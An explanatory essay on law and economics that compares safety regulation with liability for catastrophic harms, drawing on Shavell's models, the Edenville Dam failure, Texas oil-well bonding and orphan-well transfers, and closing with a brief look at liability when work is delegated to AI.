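# Ex ante safety regulation versus ex post liability when harms are catastrophic

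## Rules before harm and payment after it

Governments have two main ways of controlling activities that may injure other people. Ex ante regulation sets rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as safety standards, licences, limits and bans. Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. Victims usually enforce it by suing for this payment, called damages. Many activities are subject to both. For example, a driver can get a ticket for running a red light on an empty road, and can also be sued for hitting someone.

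The economic study of accident law took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, largely through the work of the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner. The best-known comparison of regulation and liability is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when a society does better with one and when with the other.

Ex ante regulation allows the state to act without waiting for an injury. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) gives two examples. A regulator can refuse to let a nuclear plant operate, which stops the dangerous act itself. It can also fine a hotel for opening without sprinklers, whether or not a fire ever breaks out. A tort suit, in which an accident victim sues, can begin only after someone has suffered harm.

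### A delivery van and a cyclist

A firm whose vans share the streets with cyclists can spend money to make a collision less likely, through training, better mirrors or slower schedules. Economists call this spending "care" and write it as x. The chance of an accident at that level of care is p(x), and the loss if one happens is h.

Without any law, the firm has no financial reason to spend anything on care, because the cyclist bears the loss. Cyclists could in principle pay the firm to drive more slowly, but as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, people do not know in advance which stranger will injure them, so they have nobody to bargain with.

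Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example whose numbers roughly fit the van. An accident costs the victim 100, say in thousands of dollars, and the injurer can choose among three levels of care. The last two columns show what the firm pays on average under each of the two liability rules.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost | Firm's cost, strict liability | Firm's cost, negligence |
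|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

The economic aim is to minimise the cost of care plus expected harm, x + p(x)h. Moderate care does this, with a total of 13. High care would prevent a few more accidents, but the firm would spend another 3 to reduce expected harm by 2.

A safety standard makes the firm take moderate care directly. The regulator orders mirrors and training costing 3, inspects the vans, and fines any firm that skips them. The firm complies as long as the expected fine is more than 3, even if none of its vans ever hits a cyclist. This works only if the regulator has chosen the right level of care from the table. If it orders high care, accidents fall but the total cost rises to 14.

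Under liability, no official tells the firm what to do. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The firm bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so its expected bill matches the social total in every row, and it keeps that bill lowest by choosing moderate care. Under negligence, injurers pay only if they took less than due care, the level the court demands. If the court sets due care at moderate, the firm spends 3 because it then owes nothing more, while spending nothing would leave it with an expected bill of 15. Shavell credits a 1973 paper by John Brown with the first formal proof that both rules lead to the right level of care. The proof assumes that firms know the odds, can pay, and face a suit every time they cause harm.

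Shavell claims only that courts behave roughly as if they were minimising x + p(x)h, since they demand more care when harm is more likely, larger or easier to prevent. Judges do not explicitly do this calculation. The American judge Learned Hand came closest, in a 1947 opinion that called a party negligent if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the loss times its size.

Negligence is the ordinary rule. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, and generally require that the activity also be uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the uncommonness requirement because it exempts hunting and construction from strict liability no matter how much harm they do.

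A court needs to measure the harm under strict liability, but under negligence it must also establish what the firm did and what it should have done. Some precautions leave no evidence, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. Under negligence, a firm has no reason to spend money on a precaution it expects courts to miss.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished the level of care, here how carefully the firm drives, from the activity level, how much it drives. The two rules lead to different activity levels. Suppose the first daily round of deliveries is worth 40 to the firm, a second round another 20, a third 9 and a fourth 2. Each round, driven with moderate care, costs 3 in care and 10 in expected harm. Only rounds worth more than 13 are worth making, so the firm ought to stop at two. It does so under strict liability,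 because it pays the full 13. Under negligence it pays only the 3 for care, so it also makes the third round, gaining 6 for itself while society loses 4. A firm with no liability would make all four rounds and take no care on any of them.

Most safety standards share this weakness. A rule about van mirrors, for example, doesn't limit the number of vans. The weakness grows with the harm that remains after all reasonable care, so it is minor for mowing a lawn but serious for blasting. A cap or a ban addresses it directly, provided the regulator knows how much of the activity is worth having.

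### Compensation and fairness

The economic aim does not require that the injured cyclist get any money. Compensation is a separate goal, and Shavell (2008) argues in the dictionary entry *Liability for Accidents* that lawsuits are a poor way to reach it. Legal fees, court costs and the parties' own time come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Accident insurance compensates people much more cheaply. If liability were not needed to give injurers a reason to take care, Shavell would abolish it and leave compensation to insurers.

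Shavell's analysis also leaves out fairness. Many people believe that a wrongdoer owes the victim compensation whether or not this reduces future accidents. Shavell accepts that this belief matters to people but sets it aside to simplify the analysis. He sets aside the division between rich and poor because the government can correct it through taxes and transfers, though he concedes that this argument fails if the government does not use taxes that way. So when an economist in this tradition calls one rule better than another, the claim is about total cost. Someone who thinks victims have a right to payment can accept that claim and still want victims to be able to sue.

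### A dam in Michigan

The delivery firm can probably pay for a broken leg and a bent bicycle, but the owner of the Edenville Dam in Michigan could not pay for the damage caused when the dam failed.

On paper, both safety regulation and liability applied to the dam. Its owner, Lee Mueller's company Boyce Hydro, needed a federal licence to generate electricity there, and the licence came with safety requirements. The company also stood to owe damages if the dam failed, which should have made repairs look cheap by comparison.

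The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission recorded that Boyce Hydro had ignored dam safety requirements from the commission's staff for 14 years (FERC, 2021), and it revoked the company's Edenville licence on 10 September 2018. Boyce Hydro lost the right to generate power at the dam, but the dam still held back a lake. Oversight passed to the state of Michigan, whose flood standards for dams of this kind were half as strict, according to Bridge Michigan's *Feds fine former Midland dams owner $15 million over safety violations*.

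On 19 May 2020, after three days of rain, the dam's east embankment gave way. The water overtopped the Sanford Dam downstream and flooded the city of Midland. The collapse destroyed 150 homes. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2021) estimated that it caused more than $200 million in damage and forced about 10,000 people to evacuate.

FERC fined Boyce Hydro $15 million, largely for failing to act on federal orders after the collapse, because the dam was no longer under federal oversight when it failed. The company was already bankrupt. In 2023 a federal judge ordered Mueller to pay the state about $120 million. *Judge signs $120 million order against former owner of failed Michigan dam* (PBS) quotes his lawyer as saying, "There isn't that kind of money anywhere." Mueller had filed for bankruptcy himself, but a judge denied his petition in March 2024 (King 2024, *Court denies 'bad faith' bankruptcy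 petition by owner of failed mid-Michigan dam*). The bankruptcy filing therefore did not clear his debt, but the ruling did not produce the money to pay it either.

Bridge Michigan reported evidence that Mueller knew by 2010 that the embankment might fail, yet he did not make the repairs. He repeatedly told regulators that he could not afford them. An owner who cannot afford repairs cannot afford the damages either, and once the possible damages exceed everything he owns, increasing them makes no difference to him. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, called the judgment a deterrent to other owners of critical infrastructure, which is plausible for owners who have assets to lose.

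Edenville is weak evidence for regulation, though. FERC knew of the danger and had warned for decades that the dam could not handle a major flood. But its orders went unheeded, and its heaviest sanction before the collapse did not make the dam any safer.

### Shavell's four considerations

Either regulation or liability could lead the van firm to take moderate care if regulators and firms knew everything, injurers could always pay and always faced suit, and courts and inspectors cost nothing. Shavell identifies four ways in which real cases fall short of these conditions, and the choice between regulation and liability depends on which shortfall is worst in the case at hand.

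1. Who knows more about the risk. A firm often understands its own operations better than a regulator does, and liability leaves the decision about care to the firm. Sometimes the state knows more. If only the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer, the threat of damages will not move a user who sees no danger.
2. Whether injurers can pay for the harm. If they cannot, the part of the loss beyond their assets gives them no reason for care. An inspector can insist on a precaution however poor the firm is, as long as the firm can afford the precaution.
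3. Whether injurers will face a suit. People who breathe in an odourless carcinogen may never learn that anyone has harmed them, and a firm that expects no suit has little to fear from liability.
4. Administrative cost. Courts and lawyers cost money only when harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too. The advantage can reverse: where pollution affects millions of people all the time, measuring damages victim by victim may cost more than a rule would.

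Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, while injurers' inability to pay and their chance of escaping suit favour regulation. Shavell concludes that liability should mainly govern the typical tort, but that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraint. He finds that existing law broadly follows this division.

Irreversibility is not on the list. Shavell's framework treats a loss that nobody can undo like any other loss, which a court prices as well as it can. His 2005 survey discusses things money cannot replace, such as a family photo album or the life of a child, but the difficulty he finds is deciding how much the injurer should pay and who should receive the money. He proposes that the injurer compensate victims for their financial loss and also pay a fine to the state, so that the injurer still faces the full cost. The idea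 that permanence is itself a reason to act early came from other work, notably on option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Catastrophic harm and delegation to AI

Catastrophic harm is harm so large that it exceeds the assets of whoever caused it. It may also be irreversible, meaning that nothing done later can undo it, or diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people, places or years that no single victim has good reason to sue. These three features can occur separately. The Edenville flood did far more damage than the owner could pay for, but the victims knew they had been harmed and by what, and houses can be rebuilt. When a firm's van kills a cyclist, the harm is irreversible, but the firm can pay for it if insured. A rich chemical company could afford to compensate everyone its fumes had made slightly ill, but might never face a claim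 from any of them. Shavell (1983) notes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that even a large firm can often do harm that is great in relation to its assets.

Each feature weakens liability in a different way, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Harm beyond the injurer's assets falls under the second consideration on Shavell's list and diffuse harm under the third, while irreversible harm raises a problem that is not on the list. Compulsory insurance, for instance, could cover damages that a dam owner cannot pay, but it would not help a victim who never finds out about the injury.

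Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions or take actions that a person used to take or approve. For example, a dam owner might let an AI system open the gates as the water rises, without asking the engineer who used to decide. The town downstream has as much to lose as before, but its safety now depends partly on the care taken by the developer, the firm that built the AI model, and partly on the care taken by the deployer, here the dam owner who put it to use. A household whose home has flooded would have to work out which of them to sue.

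## Shavell's model of the choice

Shavell's four considerations can conflict. A chemical firm may understand its own plant far better than any inspector, which favours liability, but be unable to pay for the damage from an explosion, which favours regulation. Shavell wrote a mathematical companion to his 1984 article to weigh such considerations against each other. The companion circulated as a working paper in 1983 and was published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984). The model covers knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of suit, but not administrative cost.

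In the model, spending on care, x, can be any amount, rather than one of the van firm's three levels. The accident probability p(x) falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. As in the van example, the social goal is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h.

The minimum lies where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

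1 = −p′(x)h

Here p′(x) is the change in accident probability per extra dollar of care. It is negative, so the minus sign makes the right-hand side positive. Economists call the solution, x*(h), the "first-best" level of care. It rises with h because a given cut in the accident probability is worth more when the accident would do more harm.

The choice between the two tools is interesting because parties differ in h, the harm an accident would cause. An accident at a firm that stores a tankful of solvent, for example, would do far more harm than one at a neighbour that stores a few drums. Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the group, from a lowest value a to a highest value b. Everything else, including assets y and the probability of suit q, is the same for everyone.

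### Care under liability alone

Suppose the only law is strict liability. A party that causes harm faces a successful suit with probability q. It then pays h if it can, and otherwise hands over everything it has, so its payment is the smaller of h and y, written min(h, y). The party chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

This is society's sum with q · min(h, y) in place of h. The party therefore takes the care that would be ideal if an accident did only that much harm. Care under liability thus equals x*(q · min(h, y)), which is Shavell's Proposition 1. This care falls below the first-best level unless suit is certain and the party can pay in full.

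A low chance of suit weakens every party's incentive to take care, rich or poor, but more dangerous parties still take more care than less dangerous ones. Limited assets have no effect on a party whose possible harm is below y, but care stops rising once possible harm exceeds y. A firm with $80,000 in assets takes the same care whether it might do $80,000 of harm or $80 million.

### Care under a single standard

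Now suppose the only law is a safety standard s, which every party must meet before it may engage in the activity. Since the regulator cannot tell the parties apart, all of them get the same s. The expected cost per party is

s + p(s) · E(h)

where E(h) is the average harm across the group. This again has the form of society's sum, so the best standard is s* = x*(E(h)), the care that would be ideal for a party posing the average risk. This is Proposition 2. Parties that pose less than the average risk have to spend too much, and parties that pose more are allowed to spend too little. Nobody spends more than s*, because without liability there is nothing to gain by it.

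The formula contains neither q nor y, so the standard applies equally to a firm with no assets and to one that expects never to face a suit.

The regulator in this model is quite well informed. It knows how care reduces accidents and what the average harm would be, and lacks only the facts about each individual party. (Shavell also studies a version in which the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties do not.)

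Economists more often compare safety rules with taxes than with liability, as Martin Weitzman did for pollution in a 1974 paper. To set either a pollution limit or a pollution tax, the state has to estimate the damage in advance. Shavell points out that under liability, a court sets the payment after the harm has happened, when it can measure the loss. In the basic model, liability therefore has no information problem, and its only defect is that injurers may not end up paying.

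### When the standard does better

Under Proposition 3, regulation is better than liability if q is low enough, if y is low enough, or if the parties are similar enough. Otherwise, liability is better.

If q or y is zero, nobody pays under liability, so nobody takes care. A regulator could produce the same result by setting s at zero, but it chooses a positive standard because that lowers the total cost to society. The standard is therefore better than liability when q is zero and, because costs change smoothly, when q is slightly above zero. As q rises, the total cost under liability falls while the cost under the standard stays the same, so if liability becomes better at some value of q, it remains better at all higher values. There is therefore a single threshold for q at any given level of assets, and the same reasoning gives a threshold for y at any given q.

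Similarity matters because a uniform standard is exactly right for the average party. That party takes too little care when liability is diluted, meaning that q is below 1 or the party's assets are too small to cover the average harm. The standard is therefore better for the average party and for others close enough to it. If most of the group is that close, the standard is better overall.

Shavell doubts that an authority would know much about the chance that a particular tree in his backyard will damage a particular neighbour's garage. Each tree is a separate problem and the owner can usually pay for a garage, so liability suits the case. The right way to pasteurise milk, however, is fairly easy to find out and differs little from one dairy to the next, so little is lost by applying a single rule to all of them.

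### A worked example

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm h that a party might do is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. First-best care is x*(h) = 10 log(0.1h), using the natural logarithm. This formula implies that the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−x/10), so an accident is certain if a party spends nothing on care, and each additional $6.93 of care halves the probability.

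First-best care then runs from about $69 for the least dangerous parties to about $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so the best uniform standard is 10 log(5,500), or $86.12.

Shavell tries three combinations of assets and probability of suit. He reports that liability does better than the standard with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, and also with $70,000 and 65%. The standard does better with $60,000 and 50%. He does not give the average costs behind this ranking, but they follow from his formulas:

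| Arrangement | Average spending on care | Average expected harm | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best care by everyone | $84.62 | $10.00 | $94.62 |
| Liability, $80,000 and 90% | $83.30 | $11.43 | $94.73 |
| Uniform standard of $86.12 | $86.12 | $10.00 | $96.12 |
| Liability, $70,000 and 65% | $79.67 | $16.51 | $96.17 |
| Liability, $60,000 and 50% | $76.44 | $23.00 | $99.44 |

The outer two cases match Shavell's results. The middle case is nearly a tie because, with assets of $70,000, the threshold for q is between 65% and 66%, which puts his example almost exactly on the boundary. On these figures the standard is better by five cents, contrary to what he reports, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the theory.

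With assets of $60,000, liability does as well as the standard only if the probability of suit is at least about 71%. If every party could pay in full, the probability would still have to be about 60%. If suit were certain, liability would do at least as well as the standard until assets fell to about $40,000, well below the average harm. Liability can therefore withstand a fair amount of dilution in this example, because the parties vary so much. The most dangerous can do ten times the harm of the least dangerous, and a uniform standard does not adjust for this difference.

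If harms ranged only from $50,000 to $60,000, the standard would become the better choice even in the case most favourable to liability, where parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued. The standard would cost less than two cents per party more than the ideal, while liability would cost about six cents more.

The tool that is better on average is not better for every party. In the case of $60,000 and 50%, the standard is better on average, but liability is better for parties that might do less than about $22,000 of harm. A party that might do $10,000 of harm costs society about $82 under liability and $88 under the standard, because the standard makes it buy precautions that its small risk does not justify. A party that might do $100,000 of harm costs about $113 under liability and $104 under the standard. This is one reason to consider using the two together.

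All these figures assume strict liability. Shavell says in a note that a negligence rule would leave the character of the results essentially the same. That is true of his propositions, but the average costs in his example change considerably. Under negligence, a party that takes due care pays nothing, which is a much larger reward than a slightly lower chance of having to pay. With this accident curve, a party will take full due care as long as h is no more than about 2.7 times q · min(h, y). Every party meets that condition in the first two liability cases, so the average cost falls to the ideal $94.62. When y is $60,000 and q is 50%, only parties with more than about $81,500 of possible harm take less than due care. The average cost is then $96.55, slightly more than under the regulatory standard.

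This better result depends on courts setting the right level of care for each party separately. Courts can do this, unlike the regulator, because they see the actual harm before they decide.

Administrative cost could also change a close result. Shavell supposes that the liability system costs about $200 per accident, since most disputes settle cheaply and only a few go to trial. The average chance of an accident under liability is about 0.0003, so the expected cost is about six cents per party. (His note prints 18 cents, which does not match the multiplication.) Inspecting a party would usually cost far more than that, although he concedes that random inspections could save a lot of money. Inspecting each party once would erase a five-cent lead for the standard. Its lead of $3.32 in the last case would survive only if checking compliance cost at most about $3 per party.

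### The same model with a million-dollar harm

Shavell's example stops at $100,000, and in none of his three cases is the harm as much as twice the injurer's assets. He does not work through a case closer to the Edenville Dam, but his formulas can be applied to one. Suppose an accident would do $1,000,000 of harm, the injurer has $100,000, and the chance of suit is 50%.

The injurer expects to pay 0.5 × $100,000, or $50,000, if an accident happens. It therefore spends $85.17 on care, which would be optimal for a $50,000 harm. This is only about $30 less than the first-best level of $115.13, but on this curve it makes an accident 20 times as likely, one chance in 5,000 instead of one in 100,000. Expected harm rises from $10 to $200, and the total cost rises from about $125 to about $285.

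With this p(x), the accident probability under liability always exceeds the first-best probability by the factor

h / (q · min(h, y))

In this case the injurer can pay for only a tenth of the harm, which reduces its expected liability by a factor of 10, and it is sued only half the time, which reduces that liability by another factor of 2.

The injurer minimizes its own costs by spending $85.17 on care, which leaves it with $10 in expected damages. Spending another $30 would cut those damages to 50 cents, saving the injurer only $9.50. That spending would save society $190, nearly all of it in losses that the injurer would never have to pay for. A negligence rule does not solve the problem at this scale, because due care would cost the injurer $115.13, while ignoring the court's standard and accepting the risk of suit costs it $95.17.

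If the possible harm were $10 million, the injurer would still spend $85.17. Expected harm would be $2,000, bringing the total cost to about $2,085, compared with an ideal of about $148.

A regulator can improve on this without being very accurate. Suppose all parties pose the same $1,000,000 risk, but the regulator bases the standard on an estimate of the harm that is ten times too high or too low.

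| Arrangement | Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best care | $115.13 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $125.13 |
| Standard, harm overestimated tenfold | $138.16 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $139.16 |
| Standard, harm underestimated tenfold | $92.10 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $192.10 |
| Liability alone | $85.17 | 1 in 5,000 | $200 | $285.17 |

Both mistaken standards cost less than liability, as would any standard between about $85 and $285 in this example. Overestimating the harm costs much less than underestimating it, because overestimating wastes $23 on care, while underestimating leaves people exposed to a large loss.

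These figures depend on the curve Shavell chose and are not estimates for real dams or chemical plants. On his curve, safety is very cheap, and each halving of the risk costs no more than the last. On a curve such as p(x) = 1/(1 + x), where further reductions soon become expensive, the same injurer would make an accident about 4.5 times as likely as it should be, instead of 20 times. The total cost would still be more than double the ideal. Where precautions are expensive, a regulator who demands too much also does more damage than in the table. Proposition 1, however, holds for any curve.

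### What the model takes for granted

In the model, all parties and society as a whole are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes. They treat a one in 100,000 chance of losing $1,000,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10. Most people would pay more than $10 to avoid such a risk, which is why they buy insurance. A society that minds one ruined town more than the same losses scattered over many years should want more care than x*(h).

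The model also measures harm in money, the same unit as the cost of care, so someone has to assign a monetary value to a death or a permanent loss before any of the formulas apply.

In Shavell's model, each accident has one injurer, and p(x) depends only on that injurer's care. The dam whose gates an AI system opens does not fit the model. The developer and the dam owner may each spend less on care if they expect the other to catch the problem.

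The model also assumes that every party has the same assets and that spending on care does not reduce what a party has left to pay in damages. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, relaxes the first assumption by letting wealth vary among injurers, which affects the case for using liability and regulation together. Shavell's 2005 survey relaxes the second for an injurer certain to face suit, who then minimises x + p(x)(y − x). Part of what such an injurer spends on safety is money it would otherwise have lost in a judgment, so care costs it less than it appears to. In theory it could even spend too much, though not when accidents are rare. In the million-dollar example the correction is trivial, since $85 is a tiny fraction of $100,000. It would matter more for a dam owner whose repairs would use up most of his money.

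The model also assumes that parties obey the standard. Shavell says imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis, and the algebra does carry over, but the comparison between regulation and liability can be very sensitive to it. In the case of $60,000 and 50%, the standard is ahead by $3.32 per party. An evader that took no care would be certain to cause an accident, at an average cost of $55,000, so one such evader in every 16,500 parties would cancel the advantage. That figure depends heavily on Shavell's curve, since few real firms would be certain to have an accident even if they spent nothing on safety. Still, Boyce Hydro ignored its regulator for 14 years, and assuming compliance would have meant treating its Edenville dam as safe.

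## When the injurer cannot pay

Lee Mueller's $120 million debt for the Edenville flood came too late to change how he maintained the dam. Safety depends on what an owner does before a disaster, when he already knows that the damages would exceed everything he has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this behaviour. Lawyers sometimes reserve "judgment-proof" for people with no assets, but Shavell applies it to anyone who could not pay in full, including some large firms. A fire could cost a hotel owner more than the hotel is worth, and liability for a drug's side effects could exhaust a large manufacturer's assets.

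### A nuclear plant with $100 million behind it

Shavell's main example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause losses in the billions, but the utility cannot lose more than its $100 million.

He gives no probabilities, so suppose an accident would do $2 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening over the plant's life. The expected harm is $20 million, but the utility expects to pay only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. If nuclear power saves it $10 million compared with coal, the utility builds the plant and expects to gain $9 million. Society has an expected loss of $10 million, leaving aside any harm from coal.

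More generally, an activity that brings its owner a benefit b is worth having only if b is greater than x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a judgment-proof owner with assets y goes ahead whenever b is greater than x + p(x)y. Society would be better off without any activity whose benefit falls between the two thresholds.

The utility also has too little reason to run the plant safely once it is built. A $2 million precaution that halved the chance of an accident would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the utility only $500,000, so the utility would not take it.

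### Why negligence works at lower asset levels

Shavell finds that a negligence rule keeps injurers careful at asset levels too low for strict liability to do so. The delivery firm's figures show why. A collision costs the victim $100,000. Moderate care costs the firm $3,000 and cuts the chance of a collision from 15% to 10%. The table gives the firm's expected cost, in thousands of dollars, when it can lose no more than its assets and the court sets due care at the moderate level.

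| Firm's assets | Strict liability, no care | Strict liability, moderate care | Negligence, no care | Negligence, moderate care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| 40 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 15 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

With assets of 40, the firm takes no care under strict liability but moderate care under negligence. Under strict liability, moderate care lowers the chance of having to pay by 5 percentage points, which justifies its cost of 3 only if the firm has more than 60 to lose. Under negligence, the same care frees the firm from liability, removing a 15% chance of losing everything, so assets of just over 20 are enough to justify it.

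Below 20, a negligence rule also fails, because risking bankruptcy is cheaper than meeting the court's standard of care. The point at which it fails depends on how quickly care reduces accidents. On the curve in Shavell's 1984 example, it fails once the possible harm exceeds about 2.7 times the injurer's assets. The utility's possible harm is 20 times its assets, so it would be negligent.

A negligence rule also doesn't correct the decision to build, just as it didn't stop the delivery firm from making one round too many. Even a rich utility can ignore all $20 million of expected harm if it takes due care, because it then isn't liable.

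### Why such firms buy little insurance

Liability insurance could in principle solve the problem, because an insurer that covers the full harm will base its premium on the full harm. But the firms with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it.

Shavell's example is an injurer with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If the chance of an accident is 1%, a policy covering the whole loss costs $1,000 at a fair price. Only $300 of this protects the injurer's own money, and the other $700 covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. An injurer who cares only about average outcomes will refuse the policy, since going without it costs $300 on average.

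Shavell shows that even people who dislike risk, and might pay extra for protection, buy no insurance if their assets are below a critical level. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common textbook assumption, the critical level in this example is about $50,000. Above that level, people buy full cover rather than partial cover, because the first $70,000 or so of cover would go entirely to the victim and still leave the injurer with nothing.

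These results assume that the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and adjust the premium accordingly. The utility's insurer could check whether a safety device is in place, but could less easily judge how well the utility trains its operators. Where insurers cannot observe care, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any. Firms that insure at all therefore buy only partial cover, and the critical level of assets is higher. This complicates the remedy of making insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

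### Texas makes its oil producers post bonds

The oil and gas industry provides some of the best evidence that real firms behave this way. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, sealing the hole so that oil, gas and other pollutants cannot leak into groundwater or the air. An unplugged well whose operator has gone bankrupt or disappeared is called an orphan well.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all drilling operators to post a bond or similar guarantee to cover any obligations they failed to meet. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law to measure how much the prospect of bankruptcy had affected safety. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record, so a poor firm with a bad record could no longer operate as cheaply as before.

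Four-fifths of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, and the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000. In his online appendix, Boomhower estimates the cost of one contaminated water source at about $4.3 million, more than four times the annual revenue of most of these firms.

The bond requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil industry, had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. So for a year, Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price.

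| Outcome | Smaller firms | Largest fifth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share leaving the industry, year before the requirement and year it took effect | 16.5%, then 28.3% (smallest fifth) | 7.0%, then 7.1% |
| Share of leases changing hands, ordinary years and year it took effect | 9.0%, then 15.6% (smallest three-fifths) | 8.9%, then 8.6% |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing firms, before and after | 0.089, then 0.029 (smallest four-fifths) | 0.017, then 0.010 |
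| Violations of water-protection rules | Down by a third (smallest four-fifths) | No meaningful change |

Across all firms, the annual exit rate rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points from a base of roughly 10%. Among the smallest 80% of firms, becoming bonded reduced a firm's oil and gas output by about 5%. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect, so the renewal paperwork did not cause these changes. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

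Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Boomhower estimated a fall of 51% when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout evidence is weaker than the rest because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he could not show that small operators accounted for the change.

Shavell's theory predicts this difference between small and large firms. A large firm already expected to pay for the damage it caused, so a bond added little to its incentives. A small firm had been able to leave others to pay for part of the damage, and the bond reduced that advantage.

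The improvement came partly from firms taking more care and partly from firms leaving the market. The American Economic Association notes that the drillers with the worst environmental records left. Their exit is a gain if they were causing more harm than their oil was worth. A high exit rate does not prove that they were, since a bond can also be too expensive for a careful firm with little money, but the falls in orphan wells and violations make it more plausible that the exits were a gain.

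### Selling the well to a poorer owner

A rich firm can escape liability by selling its hazard to a poor one. Suppose an old well will earn another $30,000 before it runs dry and will then cost $50,000 to plug. To a large company that expects to pay for the plugging, the well is worth minus $20,000. A small company that has posted a $10,000 bond and has nothing else to lose can collect the $30,000, forfeit the bond and make $20,000. The large company therefore gains by giving the well away, or even by paying the small one to take it. The transfer makes the two companies $40,000 better off in total without producing any more oil, because neither will pay that much of the plugging bill.

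In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) looked for this pattern among hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left were sold more often, usually to a buyer smaller than the seller.

The researchers also found that, five years after a sale, operators were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged the non-producing wells that were sold than wells that had not changed hands. The gap was larger when the buyer was small. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows in a chart that wells that went from a large firm to a small one were about 9 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that a large firm had kept.

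Wells that went to small firms were more likely to remain in production, though at lower volumes. Some of these sales may have an innocent explanation, since small operators may specialise in running old wells cheaply. But staying in production can also be a way to put off plugging. Most states do not classify a well as idle until it has produced nothing for 12 months, so an owner who cannot afford to plug a well can keep it producing a small amount.

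The study does not show how much of the gap is due to the sales themselves. Owners choose which wells to sell, and the researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, such as age, depth and past output. In the Resources for the Future podcast interview *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?*, Sarah Armitage says the analysis does not perfectly isolate cause and effect. Avoiding liability also does not easily explain the largest gap in the chart, about 13 points, which is for sales between small firms, where the seller had few assets to protect. Perhaps owners of every size sell the wells they least want to plug.

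Diversified Energy's case is harder to explain innocently. Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) report in *Too Liable To Regulate* that Diversified owned roughly 68,000 wells, about a quarter of them acquired from major producers. Chevron and EQT both sold it large portfolios of ageing wells. Some 23,000 of its wells produced no gas between 2021 and 2023. *Too Liable To Regulate* estimates that plugging all the wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion. Diversified's revenue in 2023 was $1.05 billion, and its stock market value was $1.14 billion.

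The original owners could afford to plug the wells but are no longer formally responsible for doing so. The law against fraudulent transfers might apply to some of these sales. However, the federal Bankruptcy Code covers only transfers made within two years before a bankruptcy filing, and lawyers disagree about what counts as a fair price for a well that comes with a large cleanup bill. Landowners have sued over some of the transfers, alleging that EQT knew Diversified could not afford to plug the wells it was buying.

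In 2021 Pennsylvania's environmental agency agreed to let Diversified plug just 50 abandoned wells a year. At that pace, plugging its existing wells in the state would take roughly 740 years. Macey and colleagues suggest that officials hold back because strict enforcement could bankrupt the company and leave taxpayers with the wells. Shavell's case for regulating poor firms rests on the assumption that they can at least afford the precaution. Diversified cannot afford to plug all its wells, so shutting it down would put the state's budget at risk. Regulators should demand the money for plugging before a well is drilled, while it still has oil to cover the cost.

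### Can AI developers pay?

AI developers range from some of the richest companies in history to start-ups with little besides software and staff. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether they could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose this figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not as an estimate of the harm AI might do.

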